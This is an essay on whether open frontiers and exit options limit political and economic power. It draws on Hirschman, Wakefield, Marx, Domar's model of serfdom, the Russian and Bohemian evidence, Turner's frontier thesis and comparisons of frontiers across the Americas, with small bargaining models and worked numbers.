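# Whether open frontiers and exit options limit the concentration of political and economic power

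## What it means for an exit to limit power

People who can leave are harder to exploit. An old argument in political and economic thought concludes from this that open frontiers limit power. If people can reach free land (land that ordinary people can obtain and work at little cost), another country or an unclaimed resource, the argument goes, rulers and employers must treat them well enough to keep them. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) quotes a hopeful version from a 1778 letter by Turgot, a French economist and former finance minister, who wrote that the ease of escaping to America "will oblige the European Governments to be just and enlightened."

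Scholars dispute the argument because open land has been linked to both freedom and slavery. Hirschman pointed to bands in the forests and savannahs of central Brazil and Central Africa, where a discontented family could leave and live elsewhere, and where no larger state formed. The ethnologist H. J. Nieboer, writing in 1900, used abundant land to explain slavery: if workers can easily set up on their own, a lord who wants labour has a reason to hold them by force. His contemporary Frederick Jackson Turner credited the open frontier with American democracy. Hirschman concluded only that open resources help to shape political forms, and that other features of a society determine which form results.

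Someone who gets away from a bad ruler is better off, but this does not mean that the ruler treats the people who remain any better.

### Power, frontiers and exits

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations make the important decisions and others cannot check or replace them. Political power is control over law, taxation and the use of force. Economic power is control over who works, on what terms, and who may use land, capital and machines. Each helps its holder gain the other, since wealth buys political influence and control of a government makes it easier to grow rich.

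In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes an extreme case in which a small number of people who control advanced AI make all the important decisions about the future. The world today is some way from that. Hadshar counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections, but more than two billion in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

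A frontier is territory or resources that the power in question does not yet effectively control, whether or not other people already live there. Native peoples already lived on the American frontier, for example, and lost land to the settlers who used it as an exit. An exit option is a real possibility of leaving a ruler, employer or supplier for an acceptable alternative. A frontier does not give most people an exit option if they cannot afford the journey or would starve on arrival. People can also have an exit option without a frontier, if a neighbouring state will admit them or a rival employer is hiring.

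A person's outside option is what they would get by leaving, after subtracting the cost of moving. It sets the least that a ruler or employer must offer to make them stay.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

People can respond to bad treatment by leaving an organisation or state, or by trying to change it from within through complaint, protest or voting. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, called these responses exit and voice. A customer who dislikes a product buys another brand, while a member who dislikes a union's policy can either resign or speak against it at a meeting. Economists had mostly studied exit, and political scientists had mostly studied voice. Hirschman wanted both groups to study the two together.

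Voice is an attempt to change an organisation, whereas people can exit without intending any effect on it. Hirschman remarked that the people who settled America had no thought of improving the communities they left, so any effect on those communities was unintended. When exit does improve an organisation, it works as it does in a market, where a firm that loses customers notices the fall in its income and corrects its faults. Hirschman reads Turgot's prediction as treating the state as such a firm.

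The two responses can also interfere with each other. The first people to leave are often those who care most about quality and whose complaints would have been most effective. Hirschman's examples included public schools and the Nigerian railways, where departures did not force an improvement and losing the most demanding users weakened the internal pressure for one.

Loyalty, the third term, is an attachment that makes people reluctant to leave. A loyal member puts up with more before going, and may stay and protest when a less attached member would leave.

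### A simple bargaining model

A little algebra shows how much protection an exit can give. A person produces y in a year under a ruler, who takes t of it. The same person could earn w elsewhere, and moving costs c, spread over the years so that all four amounts are on the same scale. Staying leaves the person with y − t. Leaving brings w − c, which is the outside option. The person therefore stays only if

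y − t ≥ w − c,

and the most the ruler can take without driving the person away is

t = y − (w − c).

Suppose a person produces y = 100, could get w = 70 elsewhere, and would lose c = 20 by moving. Leaving is worth 50, so the ruler can take at most 50. If c rises to 60 because the road has become dangerous or the ruler has posted guards on it, leaving is worth only 10 and the limit rises to 90, even though the land at the destination is as good as before. The limit also rises to 90 if c stays at 20 but the destination gets worse and w falls from 70 to 30. If w is 70 and c reaches 70, under the formula the ruler can take the whole 100, limited only by what a person needs to stay alive and working.

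The exit guarantees a fixed amount rather than a fixed share of output. If better tools raise y from 100 to 150 while w and c stay the same, the person can still count on only 50, and the ruler can now take 100. Growth at home helps the person only if the outside option grows too, or if something other than exit restrains the ruler. Custom, law, elections and the fear of revolt may keep t well below the limit, but the formula leaves them out.

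Loyalty raises c. Hirschman observed in the 1978 article that people know their way around the peculiar habits and frustrations of their own country, and that they cannot take this knowledge with them. If they would lose it by moving, their c is higher than the fare suggests. So the attachment that may lead people to stay and protest also lets a ruler take more from them before they leave.

The model describes how much a ruler takes, but not who makes decisions. A ruler who can take only 50 may still make every law alone. If fear of departures makes that ruler drop a tax or end a persecution, exit has checked the ruler's power, which is to that extent less concentrated. But the subjects have gained no vote or means of removing the ruler, and the check lasts only as long as the outside option does.

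### Escaping a ruler and restraining one

The escape effect is the protection an exit gives to people who use it. The disciplining effect is the better treatment a ruler or employer gives to people who stay, out of fear that they will leave. Turgot described both in his letter, writing that America would shelter the oppressed and that European governments would reform because their subjects could leave for it.

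Leaving can easily free the people who go without changing anything for those who stay. A landlord might have ten farms to let and thirty families who want one. If a tenant family emigrates and does well, the landlord lets its farm to the next family in the queue at the same rent, and the other nine tenants pay what they paid before.

Even a ruler who cannot replace the people who leave may prefer to let them go. Take 100 people with the same figures as before (y = 100 and w = 70), but suppose moving costs 20 for some and 60 for the others, and the ruler must charge everyone the same. At a rate of 50, everybody stays and the ruler collects 5,000. At 90, the people who can move cheaply leave and the others stay. If 40 can move cheaply, the remaining 60 pay 5,400 in total, so the ruler does better by charging 90. If 50 can move cheaply, a rate of 90 brings in only 4,500, so the ruler charges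 50. The less mobile half then keep 50 each, although their own outside option would have secured them only 10. With these numbers, the ruler charges 50 if at least 45 of the 100 people can move cheaply. If fewer can, the ruler charges 90, and the cheap movers' option to leave does not help the people who stay.

The outcome changes again if the ruler can tell the two groups apart and charge them different amounts. If 40 people can move cheaply, the ruler charges them 50 and everyone else 90, loses nobody and collects 7,400. The threat of exit now limits what the ruler charges, but only for the people who could have carried it out. Adam Smith noticed that rulers have a reason to discriminate in this way between kinds of property, because owners can take movable capital abroad to avoid a burdensome tax but cannot move land.

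What a ruler learns from people leaving also depends on why they left. In the small bands that Hirschman discussed, when a member left after a quarrel, the winners probably felt only satisfaction, a sense of "good riddance". Hirschman thought a band was more likely to try to improve if it lost people to a better-run band. He inferred this from the long survival of many separate bands, and admitted that there was little about it in the anthropologists' studies. He also offered a rival explanation for that survival, that bands may work badly above a certain size.

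### Four conditions

The argument that exit limits power needs four things to be true, and they are the test for every case that follows:

1. The alternative is livable.
2. Ordinary people can reach it.
3. The ruler cannot seize it or close the way to it.
4. The ruler loses something when people go.

An alternative that is livable, reachable and safe from the ruler is enough for the escape effect. The disciplining effect also requires that the ruler would lose more from people leaving than from treating them better.

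David Hume's essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) contains some of the best illustrations of how these conditions fail, though Hume wrote it to attack the doctrine that people consent to a government by remaining in its country. If people are not really free to leave, their staying does not show consent, and the government faces no pressure from the possibility that they will go.

Hume and Rousseau differ less in their logic than in their assumptions about whether someone who leaves can live elsewhere. Hume compared the subject to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. In a passage that Hirschman quotes, Rousseau describes a man in the state of nature who quarrels over a meal. The man weighs the difficulty of winning the fight against that of finding food somewhere else, and since food is easy to find, the loser wanders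 off. This is the comparison in the bargaining model, with w high and c close to zero.

Whether people can reach an exit depends on money and knowledge as well as distance. Hume asked whether a poor peasant or artisan has a free choice to leave when he knows no foreign language or manners and lives from day to day on small wages. Such a person may be unable to leave even if moving would benefit him over a lifetime, because the costs come before the gains. An average figure for c does not show this. Hirschman similarly criticized economists who praised "voting with one's feet" as more efficient than politics. He objected that differences in income and wealth make people unequally able to do it, and that racial discrimination had worsened this inequality in the United States.

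A ruler can weaken an exit option by raising c or lowering w. Laws against leaving raise c. Hume recalled that under the emperor Tiberius it was a crime for a Roman knight to try to flee to the Parthians, and that the old Muscovites forbade travel on pain of death. A ruler can lower w by following the leavers and claiming authority over them, so unsettled land protects settlers only while that claim is weak. Hume wrote that people who left to settle an uninhabited region might dream of recovering their freedom, but they would soon find that their prince still claimed them as subjects.

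Exit limits a ruler's power only if the ruler loses something when people leave, and this is the condition most often taken for granted. It is met when the people who leave take taxes, labour, soldiers or skills that the ruler cannot easily replace. A landlord with other tenants waiting loses little when one leaves, and so would an employer whose machines could do the departing workers' jobs.

This last requirement makes it harder to keep the exit open, because the more a ruler stands to lose from departures, the more reason the ruler has to prevent them. In the worked example, raising c from 20 to 60 lets the ruler take 40 more from each person, so the ruler gains from any method of confinement that costs less than 40 per person. Hume thought a prince who saw many subjects leaving would "with great reason and justice" restrain them, to stop the country from emptying. The same calculation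 underlies Nieboer's link between open land and slavery, since a valuable exit gives subjects bargaining power and so gives masters a motive to close it.

Hirschman compared two states that faced this choice at about the same time. Between 1956 and 1961 Ireland lost about 15 people per thousand each year, most of them moving from rural areas to British cities. Politicians stopped calling emigration a safety valve and began to speak of a dying country, and in 1958 an economic plan meant to develop Ireland and keep people at home passed unopposed. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to a weakening British economy with fewer jobs. East Germany lost large numbers of people to West Germany in the 1950s, and its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 rather than try to make the country more attractive to them.

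## Free land and the bargaining power of workers

Free land should raise wages, because nobody will work for an employer for less than they could earn on a farm of their own. In the bargaining model, the most an employer can take from a worker is t = y − (w − c), where y is what the worker produces now, w is what the worker could earn on the free land, and c is the cost of moving there. If the free land is as good as the employer's, w equals y, and the employer can take only c, which includes the journey, clearing the ground, tools, seed, and food until the first harvest.

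Suppose a family can grow 100 bushels of grain a year on either a landowner's land or free land, and leaving for free land costs it the equivalent of 5 bushels a year. The landowner must then pay the family at least 95 bushels to keep it, which leaves him at most 5. If his own household eats 40 bushels a year, he needs at least eight such families to feed it. Open land should therefore make it hard for landowners to live without working the land themselves.

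### Wakefield and Marx on the colonies

Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonies, thought their problem was that workers could easily get land and leave their employers. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx repeats Wakefield's story of a Mr Peel, who took provisions and equipment worth £50,000 to Swan River in Western Australia, along with 300 working-class men, women and children. Once there, Peel had no servant left to make his bed or fetch him water. Wakefield also reported that capitalists in Canada and New York had told him they had money for projects that would take years, but would not begin them with labourers who would soon leave. He doubted that even a tenth of the people in the northern United States were hired labourers, whereas in England labourers were most of the population.

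In *A View of the Art of Colonization* (1849), Wakefield traced the scarcity of labour in new countries to cheap land, and treated slavery as one of the ways colonists made up for it. He proposed making land more expensive to secure a steady supply of labour without slaves. The government would sell empty land at a "sufficient price", high enough that an immigrant had to work for wages for some years before buying a farm. It would spend the proceeds on bringing over more labourers, so that each one who left wage work to buy land paid for a replacement. With this policy, the government raises c by decree in the bargaining model.

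Marx accepted Wakefield's mechanism but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if employers in a colony could find no workers until the government put land out of reach, then wage labour in Europe must also depend on workers having lost their land. He called Wakefield's "sufficient price" for land a ransom that the labourer pays the capitalist for permission to leave wage labour. He also used Wakefield's own writing against him, citing his picture of Americans as prosperous and independent and his claim that English farm horses were better fed than English peasants.

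Wakefield promised higher wages as well as higher profits, arguing that people produce more when they work together and stay at the job. The bargaining model gives little support to the promise of higher wages. A higher c reduces the lowest wage an employer must pay, and the employer keeps any increase in output unless employers compete for workers.

The British government tried the scheme for years. Marx considered it a fiasco because emigrants went to the United States instead. Britain could put a price on its colonial land but not on American land, so workers still had an exit. Marx thought this exit was closing too, because immigrants were reaching the eastern states faster than westward migration could draw workers off.

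### Domar's model

The best-known modern version of the argument is *The Causes of Slavery* by the economist Evsey Domar (1969), which tries to explain why landlords in some places had serfs or slaves (Domar used the two words interchangeably) while others had tenants and hired hands. Domar starts with a country that has only land and labour, with equally good land everywhere. Each extra worker then adds as much to output as the last one did. Employers competing for workers bid wages up to everything a worker produces, so land earns no rent and the country fills with family farms. An idle class could not live on rent, though a government could still support one by taxing the peasants.

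Domar then makes his assumptions more realistic. Farms need livestock, buildings and skill, and some land is better than the rest, so a few owners can pay a hired man his due and keep a surplus. But as long as it costs little to start a farm, a good worker can save or borrow and leave to start his own, so most farms stay small, as in the American North in colonial times and the nineteenth century.

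Now suppose the government creates a class of landowners and gives only them the right to own land. The peasants must work for a landlord, but they can choose which one. If a landlord pays a family 60 of the 100 bushels it produces, a neighbour with idle fields gains by offering 70, and the bidding continues until the wage is close to 100. Although peasants can no longer have their own farms, plentiful land still protects them because it leaves every landlord short of workers.

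Finally, the government abolishes the peasants' right to move. Landlords no longer have to bid for their labor, so a landlord can take everything a family produces beyond what it needs to live. If a family produces 100 bushels and needs 40, the landlord can take 60. This income comes from owning the peasants, since land without them is still worth almost nothing.

Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but never all three. Free land and free peasants produce a country of family farms. Free land and non-working landowners require serfdom or slavery. Free peasants and non-working landowners can coexist once land is scarce, because an extra worker then adds little to output, wages fall towards subsistence and owners can live on rent. The rule holds strictly only in the version of his model with no capital and no differences in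 land. In the more realistic version, a few rent-earning estates survive among the family farms.

### How Russia bound its peasants

Domar took the idea from the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of how Russian peasants lost their freedom. They were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In the second half of the fifteenth century, Moscow began a long series of wars with its neighbours. It fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595, and the Crimean Tatars continually. Taxes could not pay for armies of the size it wanted, so the state gave its soldiers land and expected them to support and arm themselves from the labour of the peasants who worked it.

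From 1552 Russia conquered the Volga basin, which gave peasants better soil to move to. Large numbers of people left the centre to escape high taxes, Tatar raids and the terror of Ivan IV. This left the soldiers' estates with too few people to work them, and great nobles lured away more peasants with privileges and protection. Because the nobles were winning the competition for labour, they favoured free movement, while the soldiers opposed it.

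Ivan and the civil wars of 1598 to 1613 then broke the power of the great nobles, and the peasants lost their allies. The treasury wanted people to stay where it could tax them. Even the peasants' own villages objected to departures, because villages owed taxes jointly and those who stayed had to pay the leavers' share. The state first restricted movement and then forbade it. Kliuchevsky himself put more weight on debts that peasants could not repay, but Domar asked why the government had needed laws against moving if debt already held them in place.

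Russian peasants could reach land elsewhere and live on it, but their landlords lost so much when they left that the state stopped them from leaving. The conquest of new land made matters worse for the peasants who stayed, because it emptied the old estates.

### The limits Domar admitted

Domar wrote that free land is not sufficient for serfdom, because it produces free farmers unless a government acts. Nor is it necessary, because serfdom can outlast the free land that gave rise to it, and a government can even introduce serfdom after the free land has gone, as happened in Russian Ukraine in the eighteenth century. Nieboer had come close to claiming that free land was both necessary and sufficient when he wrote that slavery and serfdom exist only where resources are open. Domar objected that Nieboer had ignored the role of government.

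The model therefore cannot predict how peasants will fare when land becomes more plentiful. They will be better off if they stay free, but landlords now have more reason to bind them. Domar did not explain whether a government will bind peasants or leave them free, and said he would need help from historians and political scientists to do so. He had the same difficulty with the United States. The plantation South fitted his hypothesis easily, but he could not say why the North, which also had plenty of land, used so few slaves. He suggested climate and the length of the working year, without much conviction.

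He also doubted that technical progress would end slavery by itself. An owner compares profits, and will keep his slaves as long as

P_f − P_s < W_f − W_s,

where P_f and P_s are what a free worker and a slave produce, W_f is the free worker's wage and W_s is the cost of keeping a slave. Suppose that a free worker produces 120 and earns 80, while a slave produces 90 and costs 40. Free labour is more productive by 30, but it costs 40 more, so the owner makes 50 from the slave and would make only 40 from the free worker. Progress may widen the gap in output, but it may also raise the free wage, and the owner's choice depends on which moves further. Population growth is a surer way out. If crowding pushes the free wage down to 45 while the gap in output stays at 30, the owner gains by freeing everyone. Slaves in such a society, Domar wrote, "become free provided they stay poor." Legal freedom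 arrives when the workers' outside option has lost most of its value.

### England after the Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 killed a large part of the population but left the land as it was, which gave landlords a strong reason to bind the surviving peasants. Yet serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value here and offered a political explanation instead. He reasoned that the plague had probably struck estates unequally, so landlords who had lost most of their peasants would want to attract other people's, while those who had lost few would want a ban on movement. Because landlords were divided, they could not press the government effectively, and the laws that Richard II's government did pass were half-hearted and failed.

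Domar also tried an economic explanation. If landlords had switched from grain to sheep, which need more land and fewer workers, they would have had less use for serfs. But legal exports of English wool, both raw and as cloth, fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400, and then another 12% by 1450. He had no figures for smuggling or for wool used at home, and he abandoned the explanation.

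Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, trace a simpler account among historians of medieval Europe to Michael Postan and to Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas. In this account, plague deaths freed the serfs by improving their alternatives. Farms stood vacant, towns needed workers, and a lord who demanded too much lost his serfs. The account predicts that the option to leave restrains lords, which is the opposite of what happened in Russia. Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that labour became scarce across the whole continent after the plague, while serfdom declined in some countries and grew harsher in others. He concluded that scarcity explained neither outcome and that class struggle decided both.

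### Two effects of scarce labour

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, showed how the same scarcity could have both results. In their model, an employer pays for coercion, such as guards, confiscated papers and friendly courts, and also offers the worker a contract. A worker who refuses the contract gets ū − g, where ū is the outside option before any coercion and g is the harm the employer can do to someone who leaves. In the earlier notation, g is a moving cost that the employer pays to impose.

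A worker who accepts chooses an effort a, which is also the probability that the harvest succeeds. A successful harvest of x units sells at price P and brings in Px, and a failed one brings in nothing. The employer pays only after a success. The lowest wage that both keeps the worker and draws out effort a is

wage = (1 − a)k′(a) + k(a) + ū − g,

where k(a) is what the effort costs the worker and k′(a) is the cost of a little more of it. The employer's expected profit is a × (Px − wage), minus the cost of the coercion.

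Each unit of coercion, g, lowers the wage by one unit, but the employer pays the wage only if the harvest succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, a wage cut of 10 saves the employer 5 on average. If it succeeds eight times in ten, the same cut saves 8. Because effort makes success more likely, employers who get more effort have more reason to coerce. How much effort they try to get depends on Px − ū, the value of a success minus what the worker could have elsewhere.

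Scarce labour raises both the value of output, Px, and what workers can earn outside the coerced sector, ū. With fewer workers, the harvest is smaller and sells at a higher price, which makes coercion more profitable, as Domar thought. Higher outside earnings make coercion less profitable, as Postan thought. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call these the labour demand effect and the outside option effect. Coercion increases only if scarcity directly raises Px by more than it raises ū.

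The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The cost of effort is −20 ln(1 − a) and the cost of coercion is g²/80, so the employer's best choice of g is 40a.

| | Px | ū | Px − ū | Effort a | Coercion g | Worker ends with ū − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before labour becomes scarce | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.76 | 30.2 | −10.2 |
| Prices rise, few places to go | 130 | 21 | 109 | 0.81 | 32.6 | −11.6 |
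| Prices rise a little, better places to go | 110 | 40 | 70 | 0.73 | 29.1 | 10.9 |

In the second row, scarcity makes the worker's labour more valuable but leaves the worker worse off. In the third row, coercion falls only slightly, and nearly all of the worker's gain comes from the better outside option.

In this model, employers use less force on workers who have more reason to leave. This result depends on workers choosing how hard they work and employers having to pay for that effort. If employers could dictate effort, neither the price of the crop nor the outside option would change the amount of coercion.

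Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in Western Europe the shortage of people mainly improved serfs' alternatives, especially in towns, while in Eastern Europe it probably did more to raise the price of grain. That would answer Brenner's objection, though they support it with a plausible reading of history rather than a measurement. Their model also takes the cost of coercion as given, but that cost depends on politics, including whether the law allows slavery and whether courts and soldiers help catch runaways.

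### Evidence from Bohemia and elsewhere

Comparisons between countries cannot easily isolate the effect of land per worker, because countries that differ in land per worker also have different laws and rulers. Klein and Ogilvie instead compared villages within one serf society, Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. They used a 1757 tax register covering nearly every Bohemian village to measure land per household and compulsory labour in 11,349 of them. The average village had 13 or 14 households and owed its landlord 27 days of human labour a week, or 321 days with draft animals converted into human equivalents. About 16% of villages owed no compulsory labour, so Klein and Ogilvie estimated both the chance that a village owed any and the amount it owed if it did.

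Villages with more land per household tended to have more compulsory labour. In about three-quarters of villages, 10% more land per household was associated with 2% to 3.4% more human labour for the landlord. When the measure included animals, the increase was between 5% and 10% in most villages. The effect was weaker where land was more plentiful, and for human labour it disappeared in the few villages with the most land per household.

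A correlation of this kind could arise because some unrecorded feature of a village affected both its land and its burdens. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, tried to rule this out for 5,199 villages that they could match to a register of 1654. They estimated the effect using only the part of the variation in 1757 that land and farm numbers in 1654 could predict. The effects were at least as large as before, and for human labour alone they were clearly larger in most villages. The method works only if the unrecorded features began to influence labour dues after 1654, which nobody can check.

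These estimates measure the net effect of land on coercion, so they cannot isolate the outside option effect. That effect also had little chance to operate in Bohemia. Serfs needed the landlord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate, and only 3% to 4% of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, against 17% to 19% in Western Europe. Klein and colleagues found no sign that nearby towns reduced the burden on serfs. Villages closer to sizeable towns outside the estate owed more labour, perhaps because landlords sold their output in those towns.

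The result also has a simpler possible explanation. Bohemian serfs owed labour in return for their holdings, and families with larger holdings owed more, including all the work with animals. Villages with more land per household would therefore owe more labour per household even if landlords ignored labour scarcity. The study shows that plentiful land did not protect serfs who could not leave. It gives weaker support to the idea that labour scarcity drove landlords to coerce them, and it does not explain why Bohemia had serfdom in the first place.

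Quantitative work on slavery is older than this work on serfdom. It includes James Fenske's studies of whether abundant land explains African institutions. One of these studies covers land and slavery among the Egba, in what is now Nigeria, between 1830 and 1914.

Colonial Paraguay is harder to reconcile with Domar's hypothesis. Pastore (1990), in *Factor Proportions, Public Finances, and Property Rights*, found that it had the scarce labour and plentiful land the hypothesis requires, but that private Spaniards enslaved the local people at their own expense while the crown tried to stop them. From 1556 the crown replaced slavery with grants of compulsory labour, which were closer to serfdom. Flight, disease and ill-treatment kept reducing the indigenous population, and a free peasantry of mixed descent later spread over the vacated land. Compulsory labour ended in 1812, when workers were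 scarce and wages were rising, although Domar expected it to end when workers became plentiful.

Pastore concluded that slavery does not need a government. Domar had a partial answer, since he counted as "government" any organisation able to keep some order and compel people, even a single magnate. By that definition, the slave raiders were a government of sorts. Either way, empty land did not protect people from anyone nearby who had the means to capture them.

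### When landlords can close the exit

Free land makes workers freer when they can take it up themselves or when landowners must compete for their labour. A landlord acting alone has trouble preventing either. If he treats his workers badly, they go to a neighbour who is glad to have them. Landlords as a group would gain by agreeing not to take in one another's workers, but each would gain even more by breaking the agreement.

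A ruler can enforce an agreement among landlords not to compete for workers. The Bohemian crown required landlords to return one another's runaways and punished serfs who had left illegally. Klein and colleagues describe it as a referee that kept the landlords from competing. The Russian state did the same on behalf of its soldiers once the great nobles were too weak to object. In England after the plague, landlords wanted different things and the government's laws did not work, so peasants could use the scarcity of labour to get better terms.

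Workers are in the most danger when their produce sells at a high price, they have few other places to go, and a ruler depends on the landlords for soldiers or taxes. More land may then harm them, as the conquest of the Volga did. Who receives the land also matters. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* (Conning, 2004) rebuilt Domar's model to include the initial distribution of land rights. The paper used the model to explain why family farms became the norm in some regions, while otherwise similar regions came under large estates surrounded by poor households with too little land to live on.

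## Turner's thesis that free land made America democratic

The historian Frederick Jackson Turner thought that the open land in the American North, which had puzzled Domar, had made Americans free. Turner's *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* (1893) claims that free land, its continuous retreat and the westward advance of settlement explain American development. The Census Bureau had recently reported that the country no longer had a frontier line, meaning the edge of the area with at least two people per square mile. Turner's thesis became conventional wisdom among American scholars. Historians have since moved away from it, but people writing about Mars and open AI models still borrow it.

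### From free land to the vote

Turner argued that a family that owns its farm does not depend on a landlord or employer for its living, and so can disagree with them without risking it. In his words, "economic power secures political power." Settlers who had cleared their own land expected equal treatment, and when they formed states they wrote this into their constitutions. Ohio, Indiana, Illinois and Missouri joined the Union with what Turner called complete democracy, meaning votes for white men. The older states then had to widen their own franchise, because the new ones were attracting their people. Turner also believed that easterners would refuse low wages while they could go west. That is a claim about migration and needs its own evidence.

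Turner's claim that the West made the East more democratic is a claim about the disciplining effect, and his evidence for it is thin. His main examples are New York, where the western part of the state forced an extension of the suffrage in 1821, and Virginia, where the west won a more liberal franchise in the constitution of 1830. The people who won these changes still lived in their states, in the western counties, and sent delegates to a convention to argue and vote, which in Hirschman's terms is voice. The frontier helped by giving discontented people a region of their own, with enough inhabitants to have political influence.

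Some easterners who worried about people leaving wanted to stop them. In 1824 a Virginian named Smyth complained in Congress that land sales were draining the seaboard states of their best people, and he proposed a permanent western limit to the United States. In colonial Virginia and South Carolina, coastal politicians had drawn legislative districts that kept the interior in a minority. Other easterners had little regret about losing the pioneers. Timothy Dwight, the president of Yale College, thought them too idle, talkative and shiftless to acquire property or character. Turner himself reported all of this and added that the attempts to hold back the West failed. He also mentioned that city labourers were demanding a share in government in the same years, which gave the older states another reason to extend the vote.

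### Taking the land and handing it out

People already lived on the land Turner called free, but the Census Bureau's frontier line did not show them. *Frontier Culture* (Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, 2020) reconstructs the frontier from census records and notes that the census left out most Native Americans before 1900. An area could therefore be recorded as having fewer than two people per square mile while a Native nation lived there. Settlers could have the land because the United States took it, by war and by treaties made under threat. Turner treated Andrew Jackson as the embodiment of frontier democracy. Jackson owed part of his following to his campaigns against Native peoples, and as president he signed the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which led to the expulsion of the Cherokee and other nations from the Southeast.

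The frontier gave settlers an exit option by taking one from Native peoples, who lost the land that had kept them independent and came under a government in which they had no say. This concentrated power over Native peoples, even if the frontier spread power among settlers. *The Myth of the Frontier* (García-Jimeno and Robinson, 2011) describes how frontier expansion across the Americas went along with the expropriation and often the annihilation of indigenous communities.

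As Hume would have expected, settlers who moved west remained under their government and extended its claim to the land. Frymer (2014), in *A Rush and a Push and the Land Is Ours*, argues that the American state lacked a large army but could hold new territory by using land policy to direct where people settled. The same policies let it pursue a white-dominated racial order while officially respecting the constitution.

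The government could not control where everyone settled. When the British tried to restrain settlement, Edmund Burke warned that people would occupy the land without grants and that garrisons could not keep them out. Many did so after independence too. From 1785 the federal government sought to sell its land at auction, but squatters already on it formed claim clubs, which worked out property rights among their members and undermined the auctions. Murtazashvili's *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights* describes how well the clubs worked. Congress responded to illegal occupation with a bill against intruders in 1807, but the government kept making concessions. Preemption laws eventually gave squatters legal title, typically to 160 acres.

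Economists have tended to praise the clubs for creating property rights where the government was slow to do so. Murtazashvili objects that the clubs wanted cheap land at the treasury's expense, and that speculators as well as farmers gained from the resulting laws. He compares the clubs with a competitive auction, which gives land to the highest bidder. An auction may be efficient, but it would also have favoured the rich on a frontier where many settlers had little money, so the clubs may have spread ownership more widely than the policy they defeated. Turner thought frontier life made pioneers hostile to control and almost antisocial, which is hard to square with the clubs. In Murtazashvili's account, squatters got their farms because they were well organised, and arriving first would have done them little good otherwise.

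### Homesteads and railroad land

The Homestead Act of 1862 came closest to making land free in Turner's sense. A settler could get up to 160 acres, about the size of an average farm, for a small fee and a promise to farm it for five years. Homesteaders received about 270 million acres. Over roughly the same period, federal and state governments gave another 170 million acres to railroad companies to pay for construction. The companies sold this land in lots of any size, typically to wealthy buyers, many of whom rented it to tenants.

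Smith (2026), in *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States*, measured the effect of the larger holdings using the grid by which the West was surveyed. Surveyors had divided the land into squares one mile on a side and numbered them from 1 to 36 within each township. Railroad companies received the odd-numbered squares along their routes, and homesteaders settled most of the even-numbered ones. Odd and even squares alternated like a checkerboard, and the numbers had nothing to do with soil quality, so any lasting difference between the two groups should come from how the government gave them out.

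In Lincoln County, Nebraska, 47% of the odd squares began in holdings of more than 640 acres, against 7% of the even ones. Smith then used 2017 tax assessments to compare about 132,000 squares in six states. The railroad squares were worth 4.5% less than their neighbours and had 23% less fixed capital, such as barns and irrigation systems. Outside the railroad grants, odd and even squares had the same value.

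The likely reason is that large owners rented their land to tenants for a share of the crop. Suppose a tenant who owes the landlord half the harvest could spend 100 on an improvement that would add 150 to the value of the crop. The tenant would keep only 75 of that 150, less than the improvement cost, and so would not make it. A farmer who owned the land or paid a fixed cash rent would keep the whole 150 and make the improvement. Smith found the largest losses in counties where sharecropping was common, and little or no loss where tenants paid cash.

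Many large owners sold to neighbours who could use the land better, but they did so slowly. In 2017 the gaps were still between 23% and 64% as large as the equivalent gaps in the early 1900s. Homestead squares inside the checkerboard were also worth less than land just outside it, so homesteaders do not seem to have gained at their neighbours' expense.

These figures measure lost output rather than power. Smith compared square miles under the same local government, so the comparison cannot show whether large landowners came to control a county or a state. But it does weaken the first step of Turner's argument, that free land gave settlers independence. The same government created both small farms and large estates in the same places, and by 1940 tenants, who lacked that independence, ran nearly 40% of the farms in the counties Smith studied.

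### Frontiers across the Americas

Turner compared the United States with Europe, where he thought of a frontier as a fortified line through dense populations. García-Jimeno and Robinson compared it with the rest of the Americas, where nearly every country had open land. They estimated the share of land that was frontier in each of 21 countries in about 1850. For the United States and Canada, they used census maps to measure the area with fewer than two people per square mile. For the other countries, they used historical maps and accounts to classify whole provinces. For South America, they also had a map Butland published in 1966. Their wide measure included provinces that were already partly settled, which their narrow measure left out.

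By this method, 72.5% of the United States was frontier, compared with 74.8% of Brazil on the narrow measure and 100% of Uruguay. The method is crude, since Uruguay can reach 100% only if its capital, Montevideo, counts as frontier. Still, the American frontier was clearly not unusually large.

The countries differed more in who received the land. Costa Rica and Colombia passed and enforced laws that resembled the Homestead Act. In most of Latin America, those in power gave frontier land to themselves and their associates. Argentina's settlement laws were generously worded, but officials broke their promises and local elites abused the settlers, who struggled to keep land they had opened up. Turner knew that land laws mattered, but he thought the frontier had shaped them. García-Jimeno and Robinson's "conditional frontier thesis" holds instead that the frontier's effect depended on the existing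 political system. If rulers already faced checks when the frontier opened, they could not easily keep the land for their friends, and settlers had a chance of the independence that Turner described. Rulers who faced no checks could use the new land to reward supporters, which helped them stay in power.

The raw comparison favours Turner's simpler version. The eleven countries with the larger frontiers had an average income per person of $11,466 in 2007, against $3,744 for the other ten. Leaving out the richest country in the first group brings its average down to about $8,000, which is still more than double. On a democracy score that runs from −10 to 10, the countries with larger frontiers averaged 2.4 between 1900 and 2007, and the others −0.4. Incomes were also slightly more equal in the first group, with an average Gini coefficient of 49 against 53. (A Gini of 0 means that everyone has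 the same income, and 100 means that one person has all of it.)

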